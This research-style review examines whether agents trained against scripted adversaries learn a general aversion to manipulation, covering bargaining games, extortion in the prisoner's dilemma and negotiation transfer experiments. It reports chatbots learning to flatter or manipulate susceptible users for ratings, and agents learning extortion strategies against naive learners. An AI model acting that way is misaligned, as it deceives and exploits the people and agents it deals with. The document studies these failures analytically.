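# Training reward-maximising agents against a scripted adversary: does the learned aversion to manipulation generalise?

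## What does it mean to train an agent against a scripted adversary?

Training against a scripted adversary is a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent, usually a neural network, practises against an opponent whose behaviour the designers have fixed in advance. The opponent may be a few lines of code or a language model running on an unchanging prompt, but neither learns from the agent. If the opponent is scripted to make exploitative offers, apply pressure or tempt the agent to deceive, and the designers reward refusal, the agent may learn to refuse very reliably. Researchers have studied parts of this setup in bargaining games, simulated robot contests and conversations between language models. It is harder to establish whether the refusals reflect a general aversion to manipulation or a habit fitted to one opponent, and no published experiment appears to test this from start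 to finish.

### Learning by reward in a bargaining game

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than from being shown the correct action. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The rule it uses to choose an action in each situation is its policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes the policy as a function that gives every possible action a probability in every state, and training adjusts that function.

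*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small bargaining game to measure how far one language model can take advantage of another. Two players divide a pot of 100 and can exchange messages and counter-offers over several turns. Each has a cost of 30, so a player's surplus is its share minus 30. Without an agreement both get 0, so a share is worth accepting only if it is above 30. In the simplest variant, the ultimatum game, one player makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it.

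What the agent maximises is the return, the total reward of an episode, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ below one:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the agent can have a surplus of 15 now or 20 two rounds later. With γ = 0.9, the later deal is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, so the agent does better to wait, but with γ = 0.8 it is worth only 12.8, so the agent does better to accept the 15 now. How long a trained agent holds out therefore depends partly on the discount factor its designers chose.

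The agent also has to explore by trying actions that do not look best so far. An agent that accepts every offer never learns that refusing a share of 20 earns 0, while accepting it earns −10. Most training methods therefore keep some randomness in the policy, but an agent that almost never refuses at first may take a long time to learn that refusing such offers earns more reward.

### Why the opponent becomes part of the environment

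When two agents learn at once, each must adapt to an opponent that keeps changing. Fixing the opponent removes that difficulty. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, explain for simulated robots that fixing one player's policy turns the two-player game into a single-player problem, because the probabilities of that player's next move then depend only on the current situation. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) likewise treats training against a fixed opponent as a standard reinforcement learning task. Both works fix the defender and train the attacker, but the same argument applies when the attacker is fixed and the defender is trained. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, train a buyer and treat the seller, a language model, as part of the buyer's environment. Their software intercepts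 any reply in which the seller goes below its own cost, so that the buyer cannot profit from the seller's mistakes.

If training works, the agent learns a best response, which is the policy with the highest expected return against the one opponent in its objective. Suppose the script offers the agent 5 in the first round and 5 more in each later round, up to 45 in the ninth, after which the game ends. With γ = 0.9, the best response is to refuse eight times and accept the ninth offer. The agent turns down even 35 and 40, which were worth having, because the schedule makes waiting profitable, but to an observer it would look like an agent that firmly refuses bad deals. Against an opponent that ends the game after the seventh round, the same policy earns nothing. Such a policy is overfitted to its opponent, meaning that it does well in training through habits that fail elsewhere.

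Negotiation researchers have long used timetables of this kind as practice opponents. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a family of them in which one parameter sets how fast the opponent concedes. "Boulware" opponents hold firm until near the deadline, and "Conceders" give way early. Chang's networks learned to exploit these opponents, with clear switches in when they accepted offers and what they bid. That counts as success in negotiation, but it should concern anyone who hopes the agent will acquire a principle, because the training optimises for exploiting the opponent.

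### What counts as an exploitative offer

An offer is exploitative if accepting it leaves the agent worse off than refusing, or if accepting is better only because of a threat made to extract compliance. In the game with a pot of 100, an offer of 20 is exploitative whatever message comes with it, because the agent loses 10 by accepting and nothing by refusing. An offer of 35 is stingy, since the other side keeps 65, but the agent still gains 5 by accepting it. An agent that rejects 35 in an ultimatum game is over-refusing, which means rejecting offers it should accept.

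If the rules allowed the opponent to fine the agent 20 for refusing, the agent would lose 15 by accepting a share of 15 and 20 by refusing it. Its best response would be to give in, so extortion needs a separate analysis.

Capable models do accept offers that leave them worse off. Wang and colleagues searched for prompts that raised an opponent's profit against a fixed target. When the target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the opponent's average surplus rose from 20.5 to 65. A deal in this game creates a total surplus of only 40 for the two players, so the target was losing about 25 a game on average, when it could have walked away and lost nothing.

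### Resisting manipulation and refraining from it

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion gives reasons and evidence that the other party can examine. Coercion restricts the other party's options by force, and deception is the special case of manipulation that plants a false belief. By these definitions, a scripted adversary can manipulate by attaching an invented deadline to a low offer, or come closer to coercion by backing the offer with a fine.

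"Steering away from manipulation" can mean that an agent resists manipulation by not letting another party steer its choices against its own interest or task. It can also mean that the agent refrains from manipulating others through deception or pressure, even when doing so would raise its reward.

Liu and colleagues train a buyer that has to resist the seller. They report that untrained models, when buying, often give in to poor offers within a few turns, reveal their price limit or overspend their budget to close a deal. The buyer's reward is its saving below its budget, divided by the gap between the budget and the seller's cost and clipped to lie between −1 and 1. Walking away earns 0. For some products, the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget. The seller may not sell below cost, so any deal on these products earns −1, and a buyer that lets the seller talk it into one does worse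 than a buyer that walks away.

An assistant that flatters a user for a good rating is an example of failing to refrain from manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

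Resisting manipulation and refraining from it differ in their incentives, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists as one of four axes for characterising manipulation, along with intent, covertness and harm. A buyer that resists a bad price usually earns more, so it can learn to resist just by maximising its return, whereas an assistant that declines to flatter may earn less. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate the susceptible ones, even when these made up only 2% of the total. To teach an agent to refrain, designers have to add a reward for refraining that outweighs the gain from manipulation.

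Learning to resist manipulation therefore does not ensure that an agent will refrain from manipulating others. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer to protect its budget, and during that training it also learned to open with aggressive prices and use persuasive talk. Neither tactic is necessarily manipulative, but a reward for surplus does nothing to stop the agent from moving from persuasion to deceit.

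### Four lessons behind the same refusals

Return to the ultimatum game and suppose that the script offers the agent a random share between 5 and 25 in every episode, always with a phrase such as "this is my final offer, everyone else has accepted". Accepting costs 15 on average. After training, the agent refuses every time. It may have learned any of the following:

- to compare payoffs, refusing a share because it is below 30;
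- to react to the adversary's phrases, refusing whatever arrives with "final offer" attached;
- to avoid manipulation in general, treating pressure as something neither to yield to nor to use;
- to refuse everything.

All four produce the same action in every training episode and earn 0, the best return available against this script. Reward-based training therefore has no basis for selecting one over the others, even with more episodes of the same kind.

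Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalise this by comparing a true goal, which the designer intends, with a proxy goal that resembles it. A training situation is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such situations never produce a training signal against pursuing the proxy. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) starts from the trained agent and defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were optimal. That set may include the designer's goal, but it also includes others.

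Trained agents do sometimes learn a different goal from the one intended. In the best-known demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and often skipped it. It could still play the game, but it was pursuing something other than the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a subtler case in which agents collect apples while monsters chase them, and can pick up shields for protection. Some agents still preferred shields to apples after the monsters had gone. In training they had received reward for eating apples and never for picking up shields, so they had the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The wrong preference persisted because it also performed well in training.

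Adding fair offers separates only one of the four lessons, refusing everything, from the others. If half the episodes bring an offer of 50 without any pressure, an agent that refuses everything averages 0, while an agent that accepts the fair offers averages 10. Agents that compare payoffs, react to phrases or avoid manipulation still earn the same reward, as long as the pressure and the bad price always occur together.

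If fair offers are rare, training may not achieve even that. If only one episode in a hundred brings an offer of 50, refusing everything lowers the average return by 0.2 per episode, so training that stops within 0.2 of the best possible return could end with either policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, if the fraction of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal throughout. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. The lesson a network learns also depends on what is easiest for it to represent and, for a language model, on all its earlier training. To find out which lesson a network has learned, an experimenter needs situations in which the four lessons call for different actions.

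### How far a lesson may carry

An agent can keep its refusals under one kind of change and lose them under another, so whether its aversion generalises needs a separate answer for each kind. Five kinds matter here.

| What changes | Example in the game with a pot of 100 |
|---|---|
| Wording | The opponent offers 20 and writes "I can't go any higher" in place of "final offer" |
| Tactic | The opponent stops pressing and invents a rival bidder, or appeals to pity |
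| Payoffs | The agent's cost rises to 45, so that a share of 40 becomes a bad deal |
| Game | The agent bids in an auction, or advises a customer |
| Opponent optimised against the agent | Someone searches for whatever message or offer still works on the finished agent |

The order only roughly tracks difficulty. An agent may handle a change of payoffs better than a clever new tactic. The optimised opponent differs in kind from the rest because it comes from a search for the agent's failures, whereas a new game exposes failures only by chance. Gleave and colleagues found that further training against one adversary protected their robots from that adversary, but that repeating the attack produced another that beat the retrained robots.

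Experiments often change several things at once. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tries to separate general strategy from memorised patterns by widening the range of budgets, removing constraints on the buyers' opening offers, raising the number of buyers from three to five and drawing them from three checkpoints of one training run. A seller that does well under all these changes has shown some breadth, but if it failed, nobody could tell which change was responsible. The three checkpoints are also closely related, and similarity between opponents can matter a good deal. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained small sellers against GPT buyers and tested them against two unseen buyers, a newer GPT model and a Claude model. One seller's pooled score improved, but it scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude,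 compared with gaps of 0.032 to 0.079 for other sellers of its size.

The transfer ratio puts a number on how much of a lesson carries over. It is the gain from training measured against a new opponent, divided by the gain against the training opponent:

transfer ratio = (score after − score before, new opponent) ÷ (score after − score before, training opponent)

Suppose an untrained agent accepts half of the bad offers, averaging −7.5, and training raises its average to 0. Against a new opponent, the same training raises its average from −7.5 to −4.5. The gains are 7.5 and 3, so the ratio of the second to the first is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative ratio means training made the agent do worse against the new opponent. If the earlier score were not subtracted, an agent that already refused the new opponent's offers before training would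 appear to have generalised well.

The same division works for a change of game or setting, provided that the scores share a scale. Tabacof and Joglekar kept one domain, used-car sales, out of training. Their 12-billion-parameter seller gained an average of 0.063 over its untrained version across all nine domains, and 0.032 on car sales. The average gain on the eight familiar domains was therefore about 0.067, which gives a ratio of roughly one half. But the interval around the car-sales gain runs from 0.003 to 0.063, which by itself allows a ratio between 0.04 and 0.94. These sellers were trained to earn more, with no reward for refusing manipulation, so the example shows only how noisy such a ratio can be when the new setting has few episodes. A high ratio can also mislead if the new opponent makes only bad offers, since an agent that refuses everything would then score a perfect 1.

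## When does maximising reward teach an agent to refuse?

An agent can generalise refusal to new opponents only if training taught it to refuse. Maximising reward is enough to teach refusal when a bad offer comes without a threat, because the agent loses no reward by refusing. An opponent that makes threats can make refusing earn less reward than accepting, and what the agent learns then depends on how the script responds to a refusal.

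### An adversary who punishes every refusal

In explicit extortion, a manipulator announces what will happen if the target does not comply. Christiano's post *Implicit extortion* describes a manipulator who makes no announcement and does some damage whenever the target fails to do what he wants. A target that learns by trial and error finds that bad outcomes follow refusal, and it begins to comply. It may never notice that someone is causing those outcomes. If a rival secretly runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product, the company may conclude only that customers dislike changes.

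In Christiano's worked example, a manipulator repeatedly demands 100 dollars from a target. Each time the target refuses, he spends 500 dollars to cause it 150 dollars of damage. A reward learner learns to pay, because losing 100 is better than losing 150, but it still refuses occasionally because it explores. Christiano assumes that it explores 10% of the time, which he considers a high rate. Over ten demands, the manipulator therefore collects 900 dollars from nine payments, spends 500 punishing one refusal, and keeps 400. He profits because a trained target seldom refuses, even though each punishment costs him five times what he demands.

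More generally, Christiano finds that the manipulator can make a profit whenever

payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > exploration rate

Payment efficiency is the manipulator's gain divided by the target's loss when the target complies. It equals 1 here because the manipulator receives everything the target pays. Destructive efficiency is the damage to the target divided by what the damage costs the manipulator, which is 150 ÷ 500 = 0.3 here. The product of the two efficiencies is 0.3, well above the exploration rate of 0.1.

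The condition is approximate, and it assumes that the manipulator punishes no harder than he needs to. If the target explored on 20% of occasions, he would collect 800 over ten demands and spend 1,000, even though 0.3 is still above 0.2. He could return to profit by reducing the damage from each punishment to just over 100. At the same efficiency, each punishment would then cost him about 333, leaving him a profit of about 133 over the ten demands. The less the target explores, the less the manipulator spends on punishment, so an agent that has settled into a fixed routine is an especially good target.

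The manipulator spends the most at the beginning. If an untrained target refuses nine demands in ten, the manipulator spends 4,500 to collect 100. Christiano points out that the manipulator can start with rewards instead, for example by paying the target 20 every time it sends 10. Once the target sends money reliably, the manipulator reduces the reward and phases in the punishment. The target learns from the difference between complying and refusing, which can stay the same throughout. Sending 10 and getting 20 back is 10 better than doing nothing, and sending 10 to avoid damage of 20 is also 10 better than refusing. Training therefore keeps reinforcing the same action while the target goes from gaining 10 a round to losing 10 a round.

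A more sophisticated learning algorithm does not remove the problem. Christiano notes that an agent that plans using a learned model of the world would learn that refusing causes harm, and would plan to pay. It could ignore any pattern whose cause it does not understand, but then it would miss many useful lessons, because it cannot explain much of what it learns from experience.

### An adversary who gives up

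Christiano's manipulator never stops punishing, so refusing never becomes worthwhile. Suppose instead that he gives up for good after k refusals in a row. Christiano does not work out this case, and the figures below extend his example. With a discount factor γ, the two options cost the agent:

paying forever: 100 + 100γ + 100γ² + … = 100 ÷ (1 − γ)

refusing until he stops: 150 + 150γ + … + 150γᵏ⁻¹ = 150(1 − γᵏ) ÷ (1 − γ)

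Refusing is cheaper when 150(1 − γᵏ) is less than 100, which means when γᵏ is greater than 1/3.

| Discount factor γ | Cost of paying forever | Largest k at which refusing is cheaper | Cost of refusing at that k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 1 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 10 | 977 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 109 | 9,984 |

An adversary who gives up after five refusals therefore teaches an agent with γ = 0.9 to refuse and an agent with γ = 0.5 to pay. If the designers treat each demand as a separate episode, γ is in effect 0 and the agent always does better by paying. If the punishment for each refusal were 300 instead of 150, the condition would become γᵏ > 2/3, and the agent with γ = 0.9 should refuse only when the adversary gives up after three refusals or fewer.

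Even when refusing is the best response, an agent may not learn it in training. Against an adversary that gives up after ten refusals, each of the first nine loses the agent 150 and brings no visible benefit. An agent that normally pays, and refuses only 10% of the time as exploration, would refuse all ten demands in a given run about once in ten billion tries. If it started out refusing half the time, it would do so about once in a thousand. Designers who want the agent to learn refusal could begin with an adversary that gives up after one or two refusals, then increase that number as training goes on.

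The agent learns this way that this particular adversary gives up. If a manipulator who never gives up took his place, the agent would lose 150 a round instead of 100, and further training would teach it to pay.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A scripted adversary can extort without making a demand or causing damage outside the game. The standard example comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In the repeated version, they play many rounds and can react to earlier ones.

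Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of fixed strategies that guarantee one player an unfair share of the rewards. Each strategy sets the probability of cooperating based only on the previous round. The table gives the strategy with an extortion factor of 3, and each player's score in the previous round minus the 1 that both get from mutual defection.

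| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates next | Extorter's score minus 1 | Victim's score minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −1 | 4 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To see why this works, count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and look at the expected change in the extorter's behaviour from one round to the next. After mutual cooperation it goes from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. That equals the extorter's figure in the third column minus three times the victim's figure in the fourth, divided by 26: (2 − 3 × 2) ÷ 26. The same formula gives the change in every row. Over a long game the extorter's rate of cooperation has to settle, so the changes must average out to zero. This forces

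extorter's average score − 1 = 3 × (victim's average score − 1)

whatever the victim does. Press and Dyson prove the same result by making a determinant equal zero, and they call the wider family zero-determinant strategies.

The victim can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's gain three times as much. Its best response is to cooperate in every round. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and defects in the other 4, so the extorter earns about 3.73 a round and the victim about 1.91. If the victim always defects, both end up with 1 a round. A learner that maximises only its own score will therefore cooperate, even though an honest partner would have let it earn 3 a round.

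Press and Dyson also simulated the learning, with the extortion factor set to 5 and a victim that improved its strategy in small steps. They tried ten different rules for the size and direction of the steps. In every case the extorter ended up with its maximum score of 3.94 and the victim with 1.59. They had no proof that every learning path must lead there, but none of the many they tried got stuck. The extorter cannot make the factor arbitrarily large, because the victim's best score would then fall towards 1, leaving the victim no reason to cooperate.

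A victim who understands that the extorter can change strategy may also refuse, accepting the loss in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. They note that resistance is futile if the extorter has fixed her strategy and is no longer paying attention. An agent trained against a fixed extortion script is in this position. A reply to Press and Dyson, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), argues that extortion strategies do not last in evolving populations, partly because two extorters hold each other to a score of 1. This does not protect an agent in training, because the designers keep the script in place however badly it would do in a population.

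Experiments with learning agents also show that the opponent's script shapes what an agent learns. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) paired the same selfish learner with different fixed "teachers" in a coin-collecting game. The learner came to exploit a teacher that always cooperated. It also learned to grab coins, though more slowly, when the teacher grabbed every coin. A teacher based on tit-for-tat, which repays cooperation and defection in kind, led the learner to cooperate, and both players earned more.

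The agent also has to perceive how the script responds. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, trained two learners against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learner that remembered the previous round learned to cooperate. The learner without memory could not connect its own defection with the opponent's next move, and both it and the opponent ended up defecting.

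Someone replying to Christiano asked who would do the extorting if reinforcement learning is so bad at long-term consequences. He answered that humans could, as could AI systems trained to imitate them or rewarded for extortion. Later experiments found that ordinary reward can also produce an extorter, as long as the agent is trained on rewards far enough into the future. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for its total score over 100 updates of its opponent's policy. The agent discovered Press and Dyson's extortion by itself when playing against a naive learner, which treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings.

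Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, obtained similar extortion even from agents that started out always defecting. Their trained agents first steered naive learners towards cooperation and later exploited them, much as in Christiano's version that begins with rewards. *Meta-Value Learning* (2023) describes a similar sequence, in which the agent draws the naive learner into cooperating and then moves to maximum extortion. Extortion can also work when the victim's network is not being updated. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, froze an agent that adapted to its opponent only within a single game of 100 rounds, and a newly trained agent still learned to extort it.

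Language models bring habits from earlier training to the same game. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models without training them on the game. The models played 30-round games against two extortion scripts and two generous ones, with 50 games for each script. The main measure was how much more often a model cooperated with generous opponents than with extorters, where 1 would be perfect discrimination. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 0.29, ranging from 0.02 for Olmo to 0.53 for Qwen3-8B. The two models tuned mainly to follow instructions averaged −0.03, and one of them, Llama, cooperated more after the opponent had betrayed it than after both had cooperated.

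Against a fixed extorter, a reward maximiser should learn to comply much as the instruction-tuned models did, though Jung and colleagues describe those models as passively compliant and open to exploitation. The reasoning models that stopped cooperating mostly ended near mutual defection, with low scores for both sides. Their resistance doesn't look like a principled aversion either. In their written reasoning, they often calculated the payoff of a single round, where defecting is always better. When the experimenters reminded Qwen that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, it became more discriminating, and its difference rose from 0.53 to 0.80. It cooperated more steadily with generous opponents, but its cooperation with extorters collapsed quickly with or without the reminder, even though cooperating was the only way to score more against a fixed extorter.

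### Extortion, trade and bad weather

An agent with a general aversion to extortion would need to distinguish extortion from everything else that makes one action less rewarding than another. Several commenters replying to Christiano doubt that there is a clear line. One suggests replacing "manipulator" with "actor" and "destructive action" with "additional action", after which the post describes almost any kind of learning. The same commenter gives several awkward cases: a seller keeps back a hamburger until the customer pays 5 dollars, a storage company locks a customer's unit until he pays 60 dollars, and a barista makes slightly worse coffee for people who do not tip. On this view, carrying an umbrella is also just learning what happens with and without one.

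Christiano answers that being expected to pay extorters attracts more of them and leaves you worse off, whereas being expected to pay trading partners brings you more trade and leaves you better off. Another participant adds that people make threats because they expect them to change your behaviour, while rain falls whether or not you own an umbrella.

The legal scholar Elhauge gives a similar test for when a threat of lawful action is coercive in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016). A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. By this test the rain is not a threat, since it would have fallen anyway, and neither is the hamburger seller's refusal to give food away. The smear campaign is contrived if the rival runs it only to control the company. The barista's case depends on whether he would have taken less care over the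 coffee if he had no hope of a tip, which a customer may be unable to find out.

Other cases depend on what one takes as the normal course of events. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* considers a bystander who will save a drowning child only for 1,000 dollars. He threatens only to do nothing, but the demand seems like blackmail because people expect him to help. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public. Elhauge's test handles the bystander reasonably well if he would have rescued the child when he couldn't charge for it, but in the strike the two sides can disagree about what the normal course of events is.

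The distinction is still useful despite these difficulties. Christiano's definition gives a clear answer in his own example, where a reputation for paying attracts more demands. But a simple scripted adversary makes its demands on a fixed schedule, regardless of the agent's reputation, so within the training environment a manipulator who punishes refusal is no different from a natural hazard such as bad weather. An agent could learn that paying attracts extortion only if the script made later demands depend on earlier payments within the period over which the agent adds up its rewards.

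### Choosing a policy instead of a payment

Under causal decision theory, an agent takes the action with the best consequences from here, which usually means giving in to an extorter who is committed to carrying out the threat. Some philosophers and AI researchers think an agent can escape extortion by using updateless decision theory (UDT) instead. Under UDT, the agent acts on the policy that would have been best to follow, taking into account how that policy affects anyone who predicts it. If manipulators choose their targets by predicting who will give in, an agent with a policy of refusing may never be threatened.

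Suppose, using Christiano's numbers, that a manipulator can tell perfectly whether a target will pay and leaves refusers alone. A policy of paying then loses 100 a day and a policy of refusing loses nothing, although anyone who did receive a demand would still save 50 by paying. If the manipulator makes demands of everyone, the payer loses 100 a day and the refuser loses 150. Comparing whole policies therefore favours refusal only to the extent that refusing prevents or ends demands. It gives no general reason to refuse a script whose demands don't depend on the kind of agent it faces.

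A second limit, according to Christiano, is that even an agent with the right decision theory has to recognise extortion. If all it sees is a correlation between changing the product and losing customers, it has no reason to think about what others predict. One reply is that the problem arises because reinforcement learning doesn't separate agents from the rest of the environment, so it learns about water balloons from a child in the same way as it learns about rain from clouds. Christiano doubts that agents are fundamentally different from other things in nature. He blames bad decision theory, lack of foresight and the failure to recognise consequences that the agent would have handled correctly had it seen them. The reply to this was that people find concepts like "agent" and "extortion" very useful, and that a fully general decision theory may be impossible to compute outside toy problems.

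A reputation built on past behaviour would give even a causal decision theorist a reason not to pay, because paying now leads to more demands later. A reward learner could in principle discover this. Christiano thinks it is basically impossible in practice, because the harm takes longer to arrive than the agent takes to adjust its policy. That is plausible for a reputation in the outside world, which may take months to form, but it is less of an obstacle in a designed game, where a script can compress the process into a few dozen rounds. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent could overcome an extorter by being aware that its opponent can change policy, and punishing it for extortion. However, punishment can't change the policy of a fixed script. A reply to Christiano proposed a simple gridworld test of whether a target can learn to defend itself.

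### Rewarding refusal directly

If the payoffs favour paying, designers can change them. In his replies, Christiano accepts that a reinforcement learner could have something like human vindictiveness "if you just change the reward function". Designers could even reward an agent whenever its action agreed with some chosen decision theory. He adds that his argument no longer really applies once the reward function determines that much of the agent's behaviour.

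In his example, the bonus for refusing has to be larger than 50, so that losing 150 and receiving the bonus is better than losing 100. It should also be smaller than 150, because above that the agent profits every time someone attacks it, and if it can influence how often demands arrive, it has a reason to attract them. Even with the bonus, the agent's owner still loses 150 when it refuses a committed manipulator, and gains from the policy only if refusal makes later demands rarer.

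The bonus also has to go to the right refusals. In the ultimatum game with a cost of 30, if the designers add 25 for every refusal, the agent does better to refuse even a fair split of 50, which leaves it a surplus of only 20. The designers therefore have to pay the bonus only when someone has labelled the demand as extortion, and labels can be wrong. With a bonus of 60, the agent still learns to refuse Christiano's manipulator if the labeller misses fewer than one in six extortionate demands, and still accepts fair deals worth 20 if the labeller wrongly flags fewer than one in three of them. With a bonus of 100, the agent would refuse the manipulator even if the labeller missed almost half of the extortionate demands, but it would start refusing those fair deals once the labeller flagged more than one in five.

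A bonus for refusing extortion assumes that someone can tell which demands are extortionate. In training against a scripted adversary, the designers can, because they wrote the script. They can therefore train an agent to refuse even when refusing loses money, which ordinary reward would not teach. Outside training, nobody labels the smear campaign, so the agent has to rely on whatever cues accompanied the bonus in training. These may be no more than patterns specific to one script.

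## Does resistance learned against one opponent hold against others?

In the few experiments that test it, part of what an agent learns against one opponent carries over to others. Simple rules, such as never exceeding a budget, carry over almost completely. Skill at getting good terms carries over less reliably, and in one case it vanished against an unfamiliar opponent. The best positive evidence comes from the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained against a single seller. None of these experiments rewards an agent for refusing manipulation as such, so they provide only indirect evidence about a general aversion to it.

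### A buyer trained against one seller

The buyer and the seller both started as the same open model, Qwen3-30B, and Liu and colleagues updated only the buyer. They used 930 Amazon product listings, each with a budget for the buyer and a cost for the seller, and kept 128 of them for testing after training on the other 802. Neither side knows the other's limit, and each can send at most six messages. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

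reward = (B − P) ÷ |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. For a bottle of cologne with a budget of 56 dollars and a cost of 23.24, a price of 30 earns 26 ÷ 32.76 = 0.79, and a price of 56 earns 0. If the buyer ever offers more than its budget, the negotiation ends at once with a reward of −1.

The penalty probably matters a good deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models learned from examples to be selective about which deals to accept, but reinforcement learning then eroded that selectivity. The paper attributes this to a reward that gave 0 both for walking away and for accepting a deal worse than none, and it proposes an explicit penalty for bad deals. Liu and colleagues' buyer, which did face a penalty, almost stopped exceeding its budget within the first few of its 60 training updates.

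The buyer took longer to learn to haggle. Between updates 12 and 20, it made such low opening offers that the seller often walked away. It then raised them a little, and after about update 30 it lowered them again while still closing roughly 90% of possible deals. On products where a deal could benefit both sides, its average reward rose from 0.024 to 0.826.

On products that cost the seller more than the buyer's budget, the average rose from −0.438 towards 0, so the buyer was learning to walk away. This is the closest the study comes to teaching an agent to refuse an exploitative offer. Judging by the overall average, though, fewer than one product in ten was of this kind, so the scores mostly measure haggling over deals that were worth making.

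### The same buyer against other sellers

Liu and colleagues tested the trained buyer four times on each of the 128 products. They then replaced the seller with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that the buyer had not faced in training, set to reason at length before replying. In three more tests, they kept the original seller but added a short paragraph to its instructions. The paragraph told it to beg desperately in one test, to insult and threaten the buyer in another, and to refuse almost every offer in the third.

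The table gives the average rewards and the transfer ratios calculated from them. For example, training raised the reward by 0.68 against GPT-5.4 and by 0.75 against the training seller, a ratio of 0.91.

| Seller | Reward before training | Reward after training | Transfer ratio | Negotiations over budget, before and after | Transfer ratio without budget penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.013 | 0.766 | – | 10.4%, 0.1% | – |
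| GPT-5.4 | −0.274 | 0.408 | 0.91 | 32.4%, 0.0% | 0.55 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.94 | 7.8%, 0.2% | 0.98 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.87 | 19.0%, 0.2% | 0.72 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | 0.64 | 36.7%, 1.2% | 0.20 |

These ratios are high, but much of the gain against the harder sellers came from staying within budget. The untrained buyer exceeded its budget in about a third of its negotiations with GPT-5.4 and with the unyielding seller, and lost a full point each time. In the last column, those negotiations count as 0, as if the buyer had walked away. The ratio then falls to 0.55 for GPT-5.4 and 0.20 for the unyielding seller, but barely changes for the begging seller.

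The trained buyer went over its budget in at most 1.2% of negotiations with any seller, even those that had drawn the untrained buyer over budget 19% to 37% of the time. A buyer should keep to its budget whoever is selling, so it did not have to adapt this habit to its opponent, whereas getting a good price depends much more on how the particular seller reacts.

The ratio for the unyielding seller is low partly because no buyer could win much from it. The trained buyer reached a deal in 40% of the cases where one was possible, compared with less than 1% for the untrained buyer and less than 7% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. By that comparison, training helped a lot against this seller, despite the low ratio.

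The untrained buyer was also so weak a baseline that almost any sensible change would have produced a large gain. GPT-5.4, which had no training on this task, is a stronger baseline. As a buyer, it earned 0.402 from the training seller and 0.182 from another copy of itself. The trained buyer earned 0.364 more than GPT-5.4 from the training seller and 0.226 more from the GPT-5.4 seller, so it kept about 62% of its lead when the seller changed.

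The published figures are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues define the buyer's share of the available savings as an average over completed deals only. A buyer that closed 75% of possible deals with GPT-5.4 and won 40.8% of the savings in them could have earned at most 0.306 on average, yet the reported reward is 0.408. The results for the three personas have the same problem. Liu and colleagues may have averaged the share over all negotiations, counting failures as 0, in which case the table is correct. If the reported rewards are too high instead, the transfer ratios are at most 0.77 for GPT-5.4, 0.73 for begging, 0.70 for insulting and 0.56 for unyielding.

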